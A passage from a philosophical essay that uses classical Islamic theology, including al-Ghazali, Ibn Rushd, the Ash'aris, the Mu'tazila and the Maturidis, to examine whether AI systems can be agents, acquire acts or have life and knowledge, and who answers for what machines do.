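He says that only animals, including humans, have actions, because willing something requires knowing it, and he thinks that nothing inanimate can know. His answer to the philosophers' example of a hand moving in a basin of water shows how narrowly he understands a person's own action. He says that the finger has no action, because the action belongs to the person whose finger it is, and that God, not the person, moves the water.

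A surgeon's robot is outside her body, like the water, so on this account the scalpel's movement is God's act and not hers. Hamid describes a machine's act as created by God, acquired by the human and mediated by the machine, but al-Ghazali's remark about the water doesn't support the claim that the human acquires it. The remark also fits poorly with his own example of the fire, since the victim's death occurs outside the killer's body too. Al-Ghazali may have thought that "killer" describes what the man chose to do and leaves open who produced the death, but he doesn't say so.

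It is also uncertain whether al-Ghazali meant to count people as agents. Later in the same discussion he says that an action brings something from non-existence into existence, and in *Moderation in Belief* he says that only God does that. If both statements are part of the definition, God is the only agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the definition by itself allows any intelligent being, including a human, to be an agent, but cites Thérèse-Anne Druart for the view that al-Ghazali may not have accepted this. His remark about the owner of the finger suggests that he did. But he was attacking the philosophers, so he may have been using ordinary language for the sake of argument.

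Both readings weaken the simple argument that denying created causes rules out machine agency. If God is the only agent, then people are not agents either. If people are agents because they have will and knowledge, then a machine that had both would also be an agent.

### Ibn Rushd on fire

Ibn Rushd agreed that not every cause is an agent. A man, for example, is an agent of his shadow only metaphorically, because his shadow cannot be separated from him. But Ibn Rushd denied that an agent must have a will. In *Tahafut al Tahafut* he defines an agent as whatever brings something from potentiality to actuality, as fire does when it makes dry wood burn. He argues that knowledge is part of what "will" means but not part of what "act" means, because one thing can actualize another without knowing it.

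He divides agents into two kinds. Natural agents always do the same thing, as heat always heats. Voluntary agents do a thing at one time and its opposite at another, and they act from knowledge and deliberation. When people say that lifeless things do not act, he thinks they mean only that such things do not act voluntarily.

Ibn Rushd replies to al-Ghazali's example of a man thrown into a fire that the thrower is the agent and the fire is his instrument, and nobody attributes an act to its instrument. But if a man dies in a fire that nobody chose to start, people say that the fire burned him, and they mean it literally. This seems right, since people also say that smallpox killed millions without thinking that the virus wanted anything. Al-Ghazali's example shows that people usually name a willing agent first when there is one, but this doesn't make the fire's action a metaphor.

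Ibn Rushd also argues that an opponent of the theologians could reverse the charge of metaphor, calling natural action literal because it is more constant, and voluntary action metaphorical. He thinks Ash'aris are especially vulnerable to this argument because they deny that people have any power to affect the world. He had therefore already noticed that the Ash'ari reason for denying action to fire also applies to human beings. Al-Ghazali could answer that having a will is enough to make something an agent, even if it has no power, but then he would have to drop his claim that acting means bringing something into existence.

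Birgül (2010), in *Discussion of Causality Based on the Conceptions of Nature*, finds a fundamental difference between the two men's ideas of nature. That difference explains why they disagree about the word "agent". The word is a reasonable name for fire if fire has a nature with an activity of its own, but misleading if fire is only the place where God usually creates burning.

Suppose a man asks an AI program to book him the cheapest flight to Cairo. The program compares several airlines, rejects one because of its baggage fee, and buys a ticket from another. Al-Ghazali would call the program an agent only if it willed the purchase and knew what it was willing, however good the result. For Ibn Rushd, the program can be an agent in the proper sense if it turns a possible booking into an actual one. But because the man set it to work, people will attribute the booking to him and treat the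 program as his instrument.

Ibn Rushd would still have to say which kind of agent the program is. It would be a voluntary agent only if knowledge and deliberation explained its choices. It buys from an airline on Monday and refuses to on Tuesday, which resembles voluntary action but does not establish it. A single nature or rule can also produce opposite results. In the philosophers' own example, which al-Ghazali reports, the sun whitens laundry and darkens faces by one nature acting on different materials. A thermostat likewise turns the heating on and off by following one rule in different conditions. Ibn Rushd therefore needs the same facts about the program to decide what kind of agent it is as al-Ghazali needs to decide whether it is an agent at all.

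### The ant and the pen

Al-Ghazali's images of pens seem well suited to an argument against machine agency. They appear in *Faith in Divine Unity and Trust in Divine Providence*, the thirty-fifth book of the *Revival*, whose theme is that "there is no agent but God". In one, a king is about to have a man beheaded but writes out a pardon instead. The man is grateful to the pen, because without it he would have died. Al-Ghazali calls this the height of ignorance. He thinks people who credit the rain for their crops, or the wind for a safe voyage, make the same mistake.

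Al-Ghazali expects his readers to accept this about pens and rain but to resist it about people. A man who gives you bread seems different from the rain because he could have kept the bread. Al-Ghazali responds with the example of an ant crawling over a sheet of paper, which sees the tip of a pen blackening the page. It cannot see the fingers, let alone the writer, so it believes the pen is doing the writing. People who know that a writer moves the pen, but think the writer acts independently, make the same mistake about the writer.

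The image is therefore mainly about the writer. Everyone already agreed that pens do not write by themselves, and al-Ghazali uses this to show that people do not act by themselves either. *Revival of Religious Learnings*, an older English version of the work, states that anyone who thinks that anything but God has power over human actions is not a true monotheist.

A reader who credits a chatbot with writing a letter may well resemble al-Ghazali's ant, which credits the pen with the writing. In *The Alchemy of Happiness*, his Persian work on the religious life, al-Ghazali adds an ant with a wider view, which sees the fingers and credits them instead. He was thinking of astronomers who explain events by the stars, but the description also fits someone who names the user or the engineer as the real author and looks no further.

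In the *Revival*, the ant comes before a parable that does distinguish pens from people. A traveller asks a sheet of paper why its face is black. The paper blames the ink, the ink blames the pen, and the pen blames the hand that cut it from a reed bed. The hand answers that it is only flesh and bone, and that a dead man's hand looks the same but writes nothing. It sends the traveller to the power that moves it, and from there he goes on to will, then knowledge, and finally God.

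A person has power, will and knowledge, although God creates them, while a pen has none of the three. If a computer also lacks them, it belongs with the pen, but showing that a computer lacks them requires a separate argument, because the pen's lack of them is assumed in the parable.

Unlike a pen, a language model also produces words that its user did not have in mind. A woman who asks a chatbot for a poem about rain does not know what the poem will say, so the knowledge behind its wording is not hers. Al-Ghazali faced a similar problem with the dead man's hand that writes whole volumes, and he said that the knowledge would be God's. An Ash'ari can likewise attribute the knowledge behind the poem to God, rather than to the woman or the program.

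### The water clock

Al-Ghazali also used a real machine to explain God's decree. In *The Ninety-Nine Beautiful Names of God*, under the name "the Arbiter", he describes a water clock that announces the times of prayer. A hollow float rests on the water in a cylinder, and a string joins it to a small container holding a ball. As water runs out through a hole in the bottom, the float sinks and pulls the string. The container tips, and the ball falls into a metal bowl with a clang. How long this takes depends on the size of the hole, which the clockmaker has calculated.

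Al-Ghazali distinguishes three stages in the clockmaker's work and matches each to something God does:

| The clockmaker | God |
|---|---|
| Plans which parts and movements will produce the sound | Plans the order of the world (*hukm*) |
| Makes the cylinder, float, string and bowl | Creates the lasting parts of the world, such as the earth and the heavens (*qada'*) |
| Cuts a hole of the right size, so that the movement is measured | Brings about events in due measure, one after another (*qadar*) |

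People are part of this order too. Al-Ghazali says that God has made righteousness lead to happiness and wickedness to misery, just as he has made medicine lead to recovery and poison to death.

The clock is a good example of a machine that does something useful without being an agent. People use it to know when to pray, but its float and ball have no purposes of their own. The ball falls on time because of the clockmaker's plan, even if he is asleep. However, the comparison also makes human lives part of the same planned order, so it cannot show that people are agents and machines are not.

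Al-Ghazali's clock comparison also challenges the first step of the simple argument. In a real clock, the falling water lowers the float and the float pulls the string. If the world is like that, created things do have effects, as Frank thought al-Ghazali believed. A strict occasionalist can answer that the comparison covers only the planning and the regular order, and that God creates the sinking, the pulling and the clang one by one. The passage does not settle the matter, because an order can be planned whether or not created things have effects.

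The clock represents an AI system's relation to God better than its relation to its developers. A clockmaker knows when the ball will fall, and God knows everything the system will do, but the developers of a language model do not know what it will write to each user. This weakens the argument that an AI system's effects belong to its developers as the clang belongs to the clockmaker.

### How the Mu'tazila would argue

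The Mu'tazila would reject the first step of the simple argument, because they thought people, as well as God, bring things into being. For them it makes sense to ask whether a machine has causal power of its own. 'Abd al-Jabbar would say it does not, because he thought power can exist only in a living body.

A machine's effects are still real events, so he has to find their source. He could trace the booking of the flight to a human being as a generated act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person generates an event by producing its cause, not the event itself. The man who types the request produces his finger movements, and the booking follows from them through a long series of events. On the encyclopedia's account, God brings the generated event into existence unless something prevents it, but the Mu'tazila did not think God therefore shared the responsibility. They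 called such events generated in order to assign them to the person.

Some Mu'tazilis traced such effects to natures instead. According to al-Shahrastani, Mu'ammar ibn 'Abbad (d. 830) taught that God creates only bodies and that bodies produce their own accidents, fire by its nature and animals by choice. On this theory, a computer really produces the heat from its case, much as Ibn Rushd's fire really burns. Al-Nazzam, by contrast, held that God moves a stone thrown into the air, but through the nature he has given it. If a computer works like the stone, its effects are God's acts but depend on what kind of thing it is.

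Unlike the Ash'ari argument, 'Abd al-Jabbar's version gives people a causal power that machines lack. But this difference depends on his view that power requires life. If something without flesh and blood could be alive, or if power did not require life, he would have to consider whether a machine could have power. Mu'ammar's theory grants activity to both people and machines and distinguishes them only by choice.

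### Which step fails

For an Ash'ari, the weak step is the third, that whatever causes nothing is not an agent. If "agent" means someone who brings things into existence, the step is true, and al-Ash'ari concluded that human beings are not agents in this sense. But if a student is an agent when she raises her hand, an Ash'ari has to reject the step, because he thinks the act is hers even though she does not cause it. The Maturidis reject it openly, since they say people are truly the agents of acts that God creates. An occasionalist therefore cannot use this step to deny that machines are agents and still count people as agents in the same sense.

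The argument does show that no machine creates anything or has power independent of God, which answers anyone who imagines a superintelligent machine as a second creator. It also weakens the inference that an AI system must be an agent because only an agent could prove a theorem or plan a journey. An Ash'ari does not accept that the thing closest to an effect produced it, so such achievements alone do not persuade him. He recognises other people as agents because, in his experience, God's custom is to join orderly acts like theirs with will and knowledge. He would need some reason to think that this custom extends to machines.

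## Whether a machine could acquire an act

By al-Ash'ari's definition, a machine would acquire an act if the act occurred in it along with a power over that act that God had created there. But nearly all the theologians held that only a living thing can have power, knowledge or will. Shihadeh (2012), in *Classical Ash‘arī Anthropology*, reports the argument that Ash'aris usually gave. People can know things and stones cannot, so the theologians eliminated each difference between such beings that could not explain this, until only life remained.

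The argument is weaker than it looks, because every knowing being the theologians had observed also ate, grew and had parents. They could reply that God knows without doing or having any of these. That leaves life as the best candidate, but partly because of how they defined it. 'Abd al-Qahir al-Baghdadi (d. 1038), an Ash'ari, records a definition of life as the attribute whose presence makes knowledge, power and will possible. By that definition, a machine that knew something would be alive, even if a biologist disagreed. Anyone arguing that a machine knows nothing because it is not alive would therefore first have to show that it is unable to know.

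A few theologians did not require life. Al-Salihi, a Mu'tazili of the late ninth century, thought that knowledge, will and power could exist in a dead object. Al-Baghdadi objected that al-Salihi then had no way to prove that God is living, since the usual proof starts from God's knowledge and power.

### Does life need the right kind of body?

The Mu'tazila of Basra held that life can exist only in a body with a sound structure and some moisture. Ash'aris rejected both conditions. Ibn Furak (d. 1015), who compiled al-Ash'ari's teachings, reports him as saying that life can exist in a single isolated atom, or in atoms combined in any way. Ash'aris said the same of knowledge, power and perception, none of which, in their view, needs sense organs. Al-Baqillani and al-Juwayni both defended this position.

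Some of their evidence came from nature. A gnat and an elephant are both alive, though their bodies are very different. A snake keeps moving after it is cut into pieces, and a badly wounded man may live for days. But none of these examples involves life without any structure, so a Mu'tazili can answer that many structures are enough for life, and that a damaged one may be enough for a while.

The theological arguments were better. Al-Juwayni argued that God lives, knows and sees without a body, and that any condition on perception must apply to God as well as to creatures. If perception required a bodily structure, God could not perceive anything. The Mu'tazila replied that God has no separate attribute of life or knowledge, so rules about where such attributes can exist do not apply to him. Ash'aris also believed that angels question the dead in their graves, where little of the body may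 be left. If life needs no structure, God can give life, knowledge and speech to the few atoms that remain.

All atoms are alike in kalam physics, so God could create life in a computer chip as easily as in a hand. Al-Juwayni thought that every lifeless thing contains an accident of death, even a stone that has never been alive. Ash'aris often described the early foetus as dead too, until God replaces its death with life in the fourth month. If every human body starts out dead, a chip's present lifelessness does not show that it must remain lifeless.

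The Ash'ari school, which gives people the least power over their acts, is therefore the most open to a living machine. Both views follow from its belief about God's power. If created things contribute nothing to what happens in them, life does not depend on flesh, and God could create it in dry silicon. 'Abd al-Jabbar held that people have real power, but that this power requires a particular kind of body, which a computer does not have.

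An Ash'ari still need not expect to meet a living machine. Shihadeh notes that Ash'aris accepted that life normally ends when a body's structure fails, which they attributed to God's custom. An Ash'ari might also treat a living computer as al-Ghazali treats a book becoming a horse, as something God could bring about but we know he has not. But al-Ghazali relied on the certainty people already have that the book has not become a horse, whereas people disagree about whether AI systems have minds. An Ash'ari who is unsure whether they do cannot use this argument, because God has not given him that certainty.

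It is also hard to say what would count as a sign of life. Ash'aris judged whether a part of the body was alive by whether it could feel pain. Al-Baqillani concluded that hair is not alive because it feels nothing. He did not count its growth as evidence of life, since plants grow and Ash'aris classed them as inanimate. Bones were a harder case, because the pain of a broken bone might be in the nerves that run through it.

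This test depends on having someone to ask. A patient can say where it hurts. A language model can say such things too, but it has learned from human writing how people talk about pain, so its words would sound much the same whether or not it felt anything. Ash'aris disagreed about whether speech requires life, and 'Abd al-Jabbar thought that God had once produced speech in a tree.

### One agent or many

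Ibn Mattawayh, a Mu'tazili of 'Abd al-Jabbar's school, argued for bodily structure from the unity of a person:

1. If life could exist in a single atom, it would make only that atom alive.
2. If every atom in a man's body had its own life, he would be a crowd of living things.
3. But he is one living thing.
4. So life requires a structure that makes his atoms into one thing.

The Mu'tazila had a moral reason to care about this, since punishment for theft is just only if the person punished is the same one who intended the theft and committed it.

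Ash'aris rejected step 3. Al-Ansari (d. 1118), a student of al-Juwayni, observed that a man with a migraine has no pain in his legs, and he took this to show that feelings belong to parts of the body and not to the whole. Opponents objected that this would make a man many knowers. Al-Ansari's student al-Makki replied that a man is many knowers, and that we call him one only by convention. Al-Makki's son, the young Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, wrote that man is "many living beings".

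This is hard to believe, because a woman who sees a bus and hears its horn knows that both belong to the same bus, and she could not know this if one atom only saw and another only heard. Al-Juwayni could have answered this objection, because he thought that when an atom somewhere in the body perceives something, God may then create knowledge of it in an atom of the heart. One such atom could know about both the sight and the sound. But the woman would then be a single atom in her own heart, which is no easier to believe.

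Al-Ash'ari said that, strictly speaking, the acquirer is the atom in which the power exists, and that the same atom obeys or disobeys God. If God created such a power in a computer, the acquirer would be an atom in one of its chips rather than the AI.

A large AI system may run on thousands of chips in several buildings. A Mu'tazili would want to know which body is the agent, and there is no good answer, because a program is not a body and the chips are no more a single body than the houses of a village are. An Ash'ari has less trouble, because he already thinks of a person as a collection of atoms. Al-Baghdadi records the view that God has assigned words such as "living" and "knowing" to the whole human being, though strictly they describe atoms. Whether to call a scattered system one agent would likewise be a question about how words are used.

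A robot with a single body is a better candidate on Mu'tazili terms. Ibn Mattawayh requires unity in his argument but doesn't mention flesh, so the argument would not exclude a robot whose parts formed a whole as an animal's do. The requirement of moisture would exclude it, but that requirement is awkward for the Mu'tazila because they believed in living jinn, which God created from fire according to the Qur'an (55:15). They could reply that jinn may no longer be fire, just as people came from clay and are not clay now, though nobody has observed whether jinn contain moisture.

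Looking human would not enable a robot to acquire an act. Most Ash'aris defined "man" by his visible shape, and Shihadeh reports that they accepted the odd consequence that a wooden statue of a man is properly called a man. Others required a heart, a liver and the rest of the organs. The majority's definition includes a humanoid robot, but it also includes a corpse, which performs no acts.

### The knowledge behind well-ordered work

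'Abd al-Jabbar and al-Ghazali both inferred from orderly work that its maker has knowledge, and AI output is a good test of that inference. *Kalām, Humans and AI* mentions machines that prove theorems, and in 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of famous open problems in a form that lets another program check that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof of thousands of lines that passes this check is about as orderly as any work can be, and nobody can dismiss it as a lucky run of plausible words.

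The system's builders, the most obvious candidates for having the knowledge, did not know the proof. They knew how to train a system that might find one, much as a father may raise a mathematician without being able to follow her work. The mathematicians whose writings the system learned from knew many of the ideas in the proof, but none had combined those ideas, or the problem would not have been open.

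Ash'aris will say that the knowledge is God's, as al-Ghazali said of the honeycomb and the dead man's writing hand. They can give this answer in every case, so it does not settle whether the system also knows anything. In their view, God created the proofs that Euclid wrote down, and Euclid still knew geometry. They have to ask whether God creates knowledge in the system along with the proof, as he does in mathematicians, or creates the proof without it, as he creates honeycombs through bees.

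The comparison with bees was more apt when machines did only one thing. A bee builds hexagonal cells, but it cannot explain why they save space or use the idea to tile a floor. An AI system can answer questions about a proof it has written, repair a step when someone finds a gap, and try the same method on another problem. In people, these abilities usually accompany understanding. God could create all of them in a machine that understands nothing, so they don't prove that the machine understands, but an Ash'ari who judges by custom should treat them as some evidence that it does.

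'Abd al-Jabbar faces a harder problem, because he infers an agent's knowledge from a skilful act and so has to identify the agent first. The computer is not alive by his standards, so it cannot act. If the proof is a generated act of the people who built the system, they should know its contents, and they do not. He might say that they know only that some proof will come out, as a man who shakes a tree knows that apples will fall but not which ones. But every line of a proof has to be right, whereas no skill is needed to determine which apples fall.

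He could also attribute the proof to God, but AI systems write falsehoods too, and he would not want to attribute those to a God who does nothing wrong. It seems he must either weaken the inference from order to knowledge or accept that something without flesh can act.

He might weaken it by appealing to his definition of knowledge as a conviction that sets the knower's mind at rest about what he believes. A correct proof on a screen does not show that whatever produced it is convinced of anything or has a mind to set at rest. A Mu'tazili could therefore say that order is a sign of knowledge in people because the two go together in them, but that nobody has established that they go together in machines.

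The preprint *Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2024, treats discovery as a mark of understanding. It argues that whoever thought of the quantum computer had to understand binary numbers, computer programs and quantum mechanics to combine them. It says that many problems at the frontier of science are of this kind, and that AI had shown promise only on narrower ones. AI systems have since solved problems at the frontier of mathematics. Either they understood something, as the preprint's test implies, or discovery is possible without understanding and the test is a bad one.

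### Will and created power

Hamid takes his definition of will from al-Taftazani, who said that to will is to select one of two possible things over the other, with purpose and knowledge. A program that buys a ticket from one airline and not another has made a selection. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, but this doesn't bring them closer to having a will, since dice also give random results. A machine may still lack purpose and knowledge, so we can't decide whether it has a will before deciding whether it knows anything.

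Hamid denies that machines have a will and describes what looks like one as a shadow of the programmer's. This does not fit language models very well, because their programmers do not will the particular poems the models write and may never learn that those poems exist.

Hamid's argument also fits poorly with the Ash'ari doctrine he is explaining. On the Ash'ari view, God creates the human will, and the act still belongs to the human being. An Ash'ari therefore cannot reject a machine's will just because it comes from outside the machine. If God created a will in a machine after its programmers had finished their work, that will would be the machine's for the same reason that a child's will is the child's and not her parents'. In his conclusion, Hamid also lists "independent" power among the things that AI lacks, although he earlier quotes al-Ghazali as saying that people do not produce their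 acts independently either.

Created power is harder to look for than will. On al-Sanusi's view it has no effect, so an arm that had it would move just like an arm that did not, and no engineer could detect the difference. Al-Ash'ari thought people know about this power because walking feels different from shivering. His argument would apply to a robot only if the robot could feel the difference between two such movements, as a person does. It is not enough that the robot's arm moves smoothly on most days and shakes when a motor is failing, since a curtain also hangs still on some days and flaps on others.

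The later Maturidis require more, because they hold that a person's particular will can turn either way while everything else stays the same. A program started twice from the same state, with the same random numbers, will normally do the same thing both times, so it seems to fail this condition. An Ash'ari would not exclude the program for this, because he thinks a human being would also do the same thing again if God created everything in her as before. A Maturidi disagrees about the human being, but he can't cite an experiment, because nobody has started a human being twice from the same state.

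### Animals, children and the insane

Some creatures have a will and act on it without being under obligation. A cat, for example, sees a bird, wants it and leaps. Ash'aris thought that life is the same kind of accident in people, jinn, angels and animals. Al-Baqillani taught that God creates the movements of animals, as he creates human acts. Al-Ash'ari's definition allows a cat to acquire its leap if God creates in the cat a power over the leap. The cat is under no obligation because it cannot know what God has commanded.

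According to a well-known saying of the Prophet, "the pen is lifted" from three people: the sleeper until he wakes, the child until he grows up, and the insane man until he recovers his reason. The pen records people's deeds. The three lack different things. Unlike the sleeper, who intends nothing, a child of eight intends a great deal. An insane man may want bread, look for it and eat it, so his will and power work, but he lacks the basic knowledge that 'Abd al-Jabbar called reason.

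Muslim jurists commonly count a child's prayer as valid, though not obligatory, if the child understands what prayer is and intends to pray. The prayer is then the child's own act, even though the child is not yet accountable for it.

Writers on AI often conflate accountability with agency. Harris and Azlan (2025), in *The Question of Intelligence in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machines are not accountable for what they do and that "no AI system can be properly referred to as an agent". The cases of the cat and the child show that the first claim could be true and the second false. Al-Attar, in Canopy Forum, is more careful. She denies *moral* agency to both animals and robots, which leaves open whether a robot could be an agent in the way a cat is.

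She also says that reserving moral agency for humans is no more objectionable than saying that bats use echolocation. The comparison does not help her much, because dolphins also echolocate and engineers have built sonar.

A language model would be a strange addition to these middle cases. It can explain the law of theft in detail but may not want anything at all, whereas children usually want things long before they can explain what the law requires of them.

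Intention is the important difference in worship. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, argues that a machine cannot lead prayer, however well it recites, because the leader must have intention, awareness of God and humility, and only a conscious believer can have these. The law about children supports him. The Shafi'i school allows a child who understands prayer to lead adults in it, so a leader needs neither full obligation nor great learning, but the child must still intend the prayer.

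Abdelnour overstates the case when he calls the idea of AI producing theology a "category error". Asking what a prayer weighs is a category error, because prayers do not have weights. But whether a machine has intentions depends on the machine, and he answers that question by assuming that statistical processing is incompatible with consciousness.

### Verdicts that depend on the soul

Several recent verdicts rest on the claim that machines have no soul. *Kalām, Humans and AI* treats the soul as the basis of consciousness and purpose and quotes a statement that only God can bestow one. Harris and Azlan follow al-Ghazali's *Revival* and the Malaysian philosopher Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas in describing the intellect as a spiritual substance. In their view, the intellect uses the brain but is distinct from it, so no machine can acquire one by becoming more complicated.

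Better performance by machines does not refute the view that the intellect is spiritual. If that view is right, no arrangement of chips or flesh can produce an intellect, since God gives it to people. The argument shows that engineers cannot make a soul, but it leaves open whether God might give one to something they have made. Harris and Azlan answer that the intellect belongs to human beings alone and that we know its nature from revelation. But they also say that the Qur'an describes jinn as moral agents who act by their own free will. If jinn can be answerable to God, revelation does not limit accountability to human beings.

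The argument from the soul is awkward for *Kalām, Humans and AI*, which draws mainly on the Mu'tazila. Its chief authority, 'Abd al-Jabbar, rejected a soul distinct from the body. Al-Attar reports that he took the spirit (*ruh*) to be breath, so he would have agreed that a computer has no spirit only in the sense that it does not breathe.

### Verdicts that depend on consciousness

Hamid relies less on the soul. He cites the theologian al-Jurjani (d. 1413) for the principle that choice requires awareness, and that whatever lacks awareness is a tool and not a real agent. He concludes that a machine's knowledge is calculation and involves no awareness.

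This is the most serious of his arguments, and an Ash'ari, a Maturidi and a Mu'tazili could all accept its principle. His evidence that machines lack awareness is weaker. He reports that studies have found no self-awareness in models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but for this he cites a 2017 book, published several years before any of them existed. He also observes that a neural network is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. That doesn't rule out awareness, since one can also describe a brain as cells passing signals to each other, and people are conscious. An Ash'ari in particular should not expect to find awareness by studying a mechanism, since he thinks God adds it.

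Hamid's wording is more cautious than his conclusion. He says that a system stays outside obligation *as long as* it lacks intention and awareness, which would leave the question open for a system that had them. There is currently no agreed test for whether a system has them.

The preprint *Artificial Intelligence* also argues that because engineers build computers to be deterministic, understanding in a computer would be an exception to the normal order. But it also holds that no law of nature is deterministic. If so, this applies to computers as much as to brains, and determinism cannot distinguish the two.

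The paper's Sufi argument concerns unveiling, a kind of knowledge that God gives to a purified heart. It differs from reasoning as tasting honey differs from reading about it. The author doubts that a machine could have such knowledge unless God created it in the machine. The author may be right, but Sufis think that most people never reach this knowledge, and these people still acquire their acts.

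### Verdicts that depend on weak performance

Many of the same works also argue from what AI could not do at the time of writing. Harris and Azlan say that AI cannot reason across fields, generalise or adapt, and that because these obstacles have lasted seven decades, researchers have hit "a dead end". The preprint says that language models rely on pattern matching and memorised shortcuts. These claims are out of date. In 2026, a single general-purpose model writes software, translates and proves new theorems.

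This also affects the argument from the soul. Harris and Azlan cited the poor reasoning of machines as empirical evidence that the intellect is spiritual. If poor reasoning supported that view, good reasoning must count against it to some extent. They could avoid this by saying that a machine might reason well without an intellect, but only by conceding that its earlier failures were never evidence for their view.

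Their best comparison still holds after the change. They say that a machine is intelligent only in the sense that an aeroplane flies, because the aeroplane does not fly by its own will. Most people would say that aeroplanes really fly, and by the same standard AI systems really solve problems. But an aeroplane does not *decide* to fly to Cairo, and an AI system may likewise solve problems without deciding anything.

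### The case for openness

Doko, in *Islamic Classical Theism and the Prospect of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Muslims should not be surprised if a machine comes to have a mind. By "strong" AI he means a system that understands things and has experiences. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings have mental states, and they are physical.
2. God has mental states, such as knowledge and will, and he is not physical.
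3. So mental states can exist in very different kinds of thing.
4. So a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of.
5. So a machine organised in the right way could have mental states.

Step 4 is functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Doko thinks minds are like pencils, which can be wood, plastic or metal as long as they write, and unlike water, which must consist of hydrogen and oxygen.

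Many Muslims will reject step 1 because they believe in an immaterial soul. Doko argues against such a soul partly from physics, saying that it would have to keep adding energy to the brain, which nobody has observed. This objection works only against a soul that moves the body, so it doesn't affect occasionalists, who believe that God creates the body's movements. But Doko also has a version of the argument for people who believe in souls. He says that God and the human soul are very different kinds of thing and both have mental states, so step 3 still follows.

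Al-Juwayni would have recognised the first half of this argument. He too reasoned that because God perceives without a body, perception does not require one. He would not have accepted step 4, which does not follow from step 3. Milk and snow are both white though made of different things, but whiteness is not defined by what it does. Classical Ash'aris thought of created knowledge in much the same way, as an accident that God can put in one atom or another.

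Doko's theory implies that engineers who copied the whole organisation of a human brain in silicon would have made a mind. Al-Juwayni would say that they had made another body, in which God might or might not create knowledge.

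## Who answers for what a machine does

Machines already do harm, whether or not God ever creates knowledge in one, and someone usually has to answer for it. The theologians worked out their views on harm at a distance through examples of arrows and stones. Suppose an archer dies just after releasing an arrow, and the arrow then kills a man. Most people would say the archer killed him, even though the archer was already dead when the man died and the dead cannot act. An AI system raises a similar puzzle because it may keep working for hours after the person who started it has gone home.

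### The archer who dies before his arrow lands

The Mu'tazila called the arrow's flight, the wound and the death generated acts. Their word for generation, *tawlid*, comes from the Arabic for giving birth. Al-Jurjani defines it as an agent bringing about one act by means of another, as when turning the hand turns a key. Valiuddin's *Mu'tazilism* gives the example of a man who moves his finger and so moves the ring on it. He is the one who moves the ring, even if he does not intend to.

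Bishr ibn al-Mu'tamir (d. 825), who founded the Baghdad branch of the Mu'tazili school, made the theory popular. He held that whatever results from a man's act is also his act. If one man blinds another, the blindness is the attacker's act. If someone sets a broken leg properly, the healing is that person's act, and a cook who mixes the ingredients of a sweet produces its taste. Most Mu'tazilis accepted the theory but not all of these examples, because they did not want to say that people can make things like colours or health.

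They assigned the arrow's flight to the archer mainly because it varies with his power and aims. Seyithan Can (2025), in *Yapay Zekâda Eylemin Teolojik Açıdan Sorumluluğu* ("The Theological Responsibility of Action in Artificial Intelligence"), reports their examples. A stone goes in the direction the thrower chooses, and a man who wants to hurt someone hits harder than a man who doesn't. This extends 'Abd al-Jabbar's argument from motives to events outside the body. The hungry woman's walking depends on her, and so does the kitchen door's opening when she pushes it.

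The archer's death was no obstacle, because the Mu'tazila held that power comes before the act. By al-Baghdadi's hostile account, they accepted that a man could be the agent of something a hundred years after he died, when his body had fallen to pieces. Most people think something similar about a man who buries a mine under a road. If it kills a traveller after he has died of old age, he has still killed the traveller.

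Three other early Mu'tazilis gave different answers. Al-Nazzam held that people produce only their own movements, so an arrow's flight is God's act. This fits awkwardly with his doctrine, reported by Valiuddin, that God has no power to do evil. If God moves the arrow that kills an innocent man, al-Nazzam must say that the evil lies in the archer's movement and not in the arrow's. That would be a reasonable position, since an arrow's movement is not evil in itself.

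Mu'ammar, who had taught Bishr, attributed accidents to the bodies they exist in. He therefore assigned an arrow's flight to the arrow and the wound to the body it struck. On his view, if someone throws a stone at a man and his head swells, the swelling is the act of the man's own head.

Thumama ibn Ashras (d. 828) concluded that generated acts have no author. If an archer died before his arrow killed someone, naming him as the author of the death would mean that a dead man was acting, and naming God would make God the author of an evil. Thumama's theory avoided both results but created a serious problem for a theologian. The usual proof of God's existence says that whatever begins to exist needs a maker, and on his theory an arrow's flight begins to exist without one.

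All these men could agree that the archer did wrong when he let go of the string, but they disagreed about whether the death was part of his act or only followed it.

Unlike an AI agent, an arrow never chooses between two targets. Al-Iskafi, a ninth-century member of the Baghdad branch, had a definition of generated acts that seems to allow for this difference. He counted an act as generated if it can happen without the person intending it, which would include nearly everything an AI agent does after someone starts it.

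The theory is limited by 'Abd al-Jabbar's view that only one being can have power over a particular act. If a man persuades his brother to shoot someone, he must answer for the persuasion, but he has not generated his brother's act. The people who build an AI system can therefore generate its actions only if the system is not an agent. If it were one, they would answer for making and releasing it.

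### Does human power stop at the skin?

Ash'aris rejected the whole idea of generated acts. They held that a person's created power has no connection with anything outside its locus, the part of the body in which it exists. An archer acquires the pull of his arm and the opening of his fingers. God creates the flight, the wound and the pain, and he could have left the arrow hanging in the air.

Can reports an argument for this from al-Baqillani, which runs roughly as follows:

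1. Whoever has power over a thing also has power over its opposite.
2. So if the archer had power over the arrow's flight, he could also stop the arrow in the air.
3. He cannot stop it.
4. So he has no power over its flight.

Step 1 is a Mu'tazili principle that al-Ash'ari denied, so the argument works only as an attack on the Mu'tazila. They could reply, with good reason, that the archer had power over both the flight and its opposite until he let go, because he could have kept hold of the string.

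Al-Baqillani's other argument does rest on Ash'ari principles. A created power exists only together with its act, so the archer's power over his fingers is gone by the time the arrow strikes. Anyone who accepts the Ash'ari account of power has to accept this conclusion, but the Mu'tazila rejected that account.

Can thinks the Ash'aris never say clearly whether people are responsible for such effects. He infers from their stress on God's power that they leave the matter to God, who will punish or forgive as he pleases. This underestimates their position, because an archer who does not produce a death may still have acquired the act of shooting at a man, knowing what God usually creates when people do that. Many Shafi'i and Maliki judges were Ash'aris, and their theology did not require them to acquit archers.

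The Maturidis agreed that human power does not reach beyond the body. They argued that a man can refrain from his own act, but once he has pushed a stone down a hill he cannot stop it, and it may or may not keep rolling. They concluded that God creates the rolling and that it is not the man's act. Yet they still held him responsible. In Can's summary, someone who intends a result and sets up its causes owes compensation for it in this world and deserves punishment in the next.

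The Maturidis therefore separated producing an effect from answering for it, though Bishr had joined the two. In their view, a person can answer for a death that God created, provided the person meant it to happen.

### Are developers responsible for everything an AI does?

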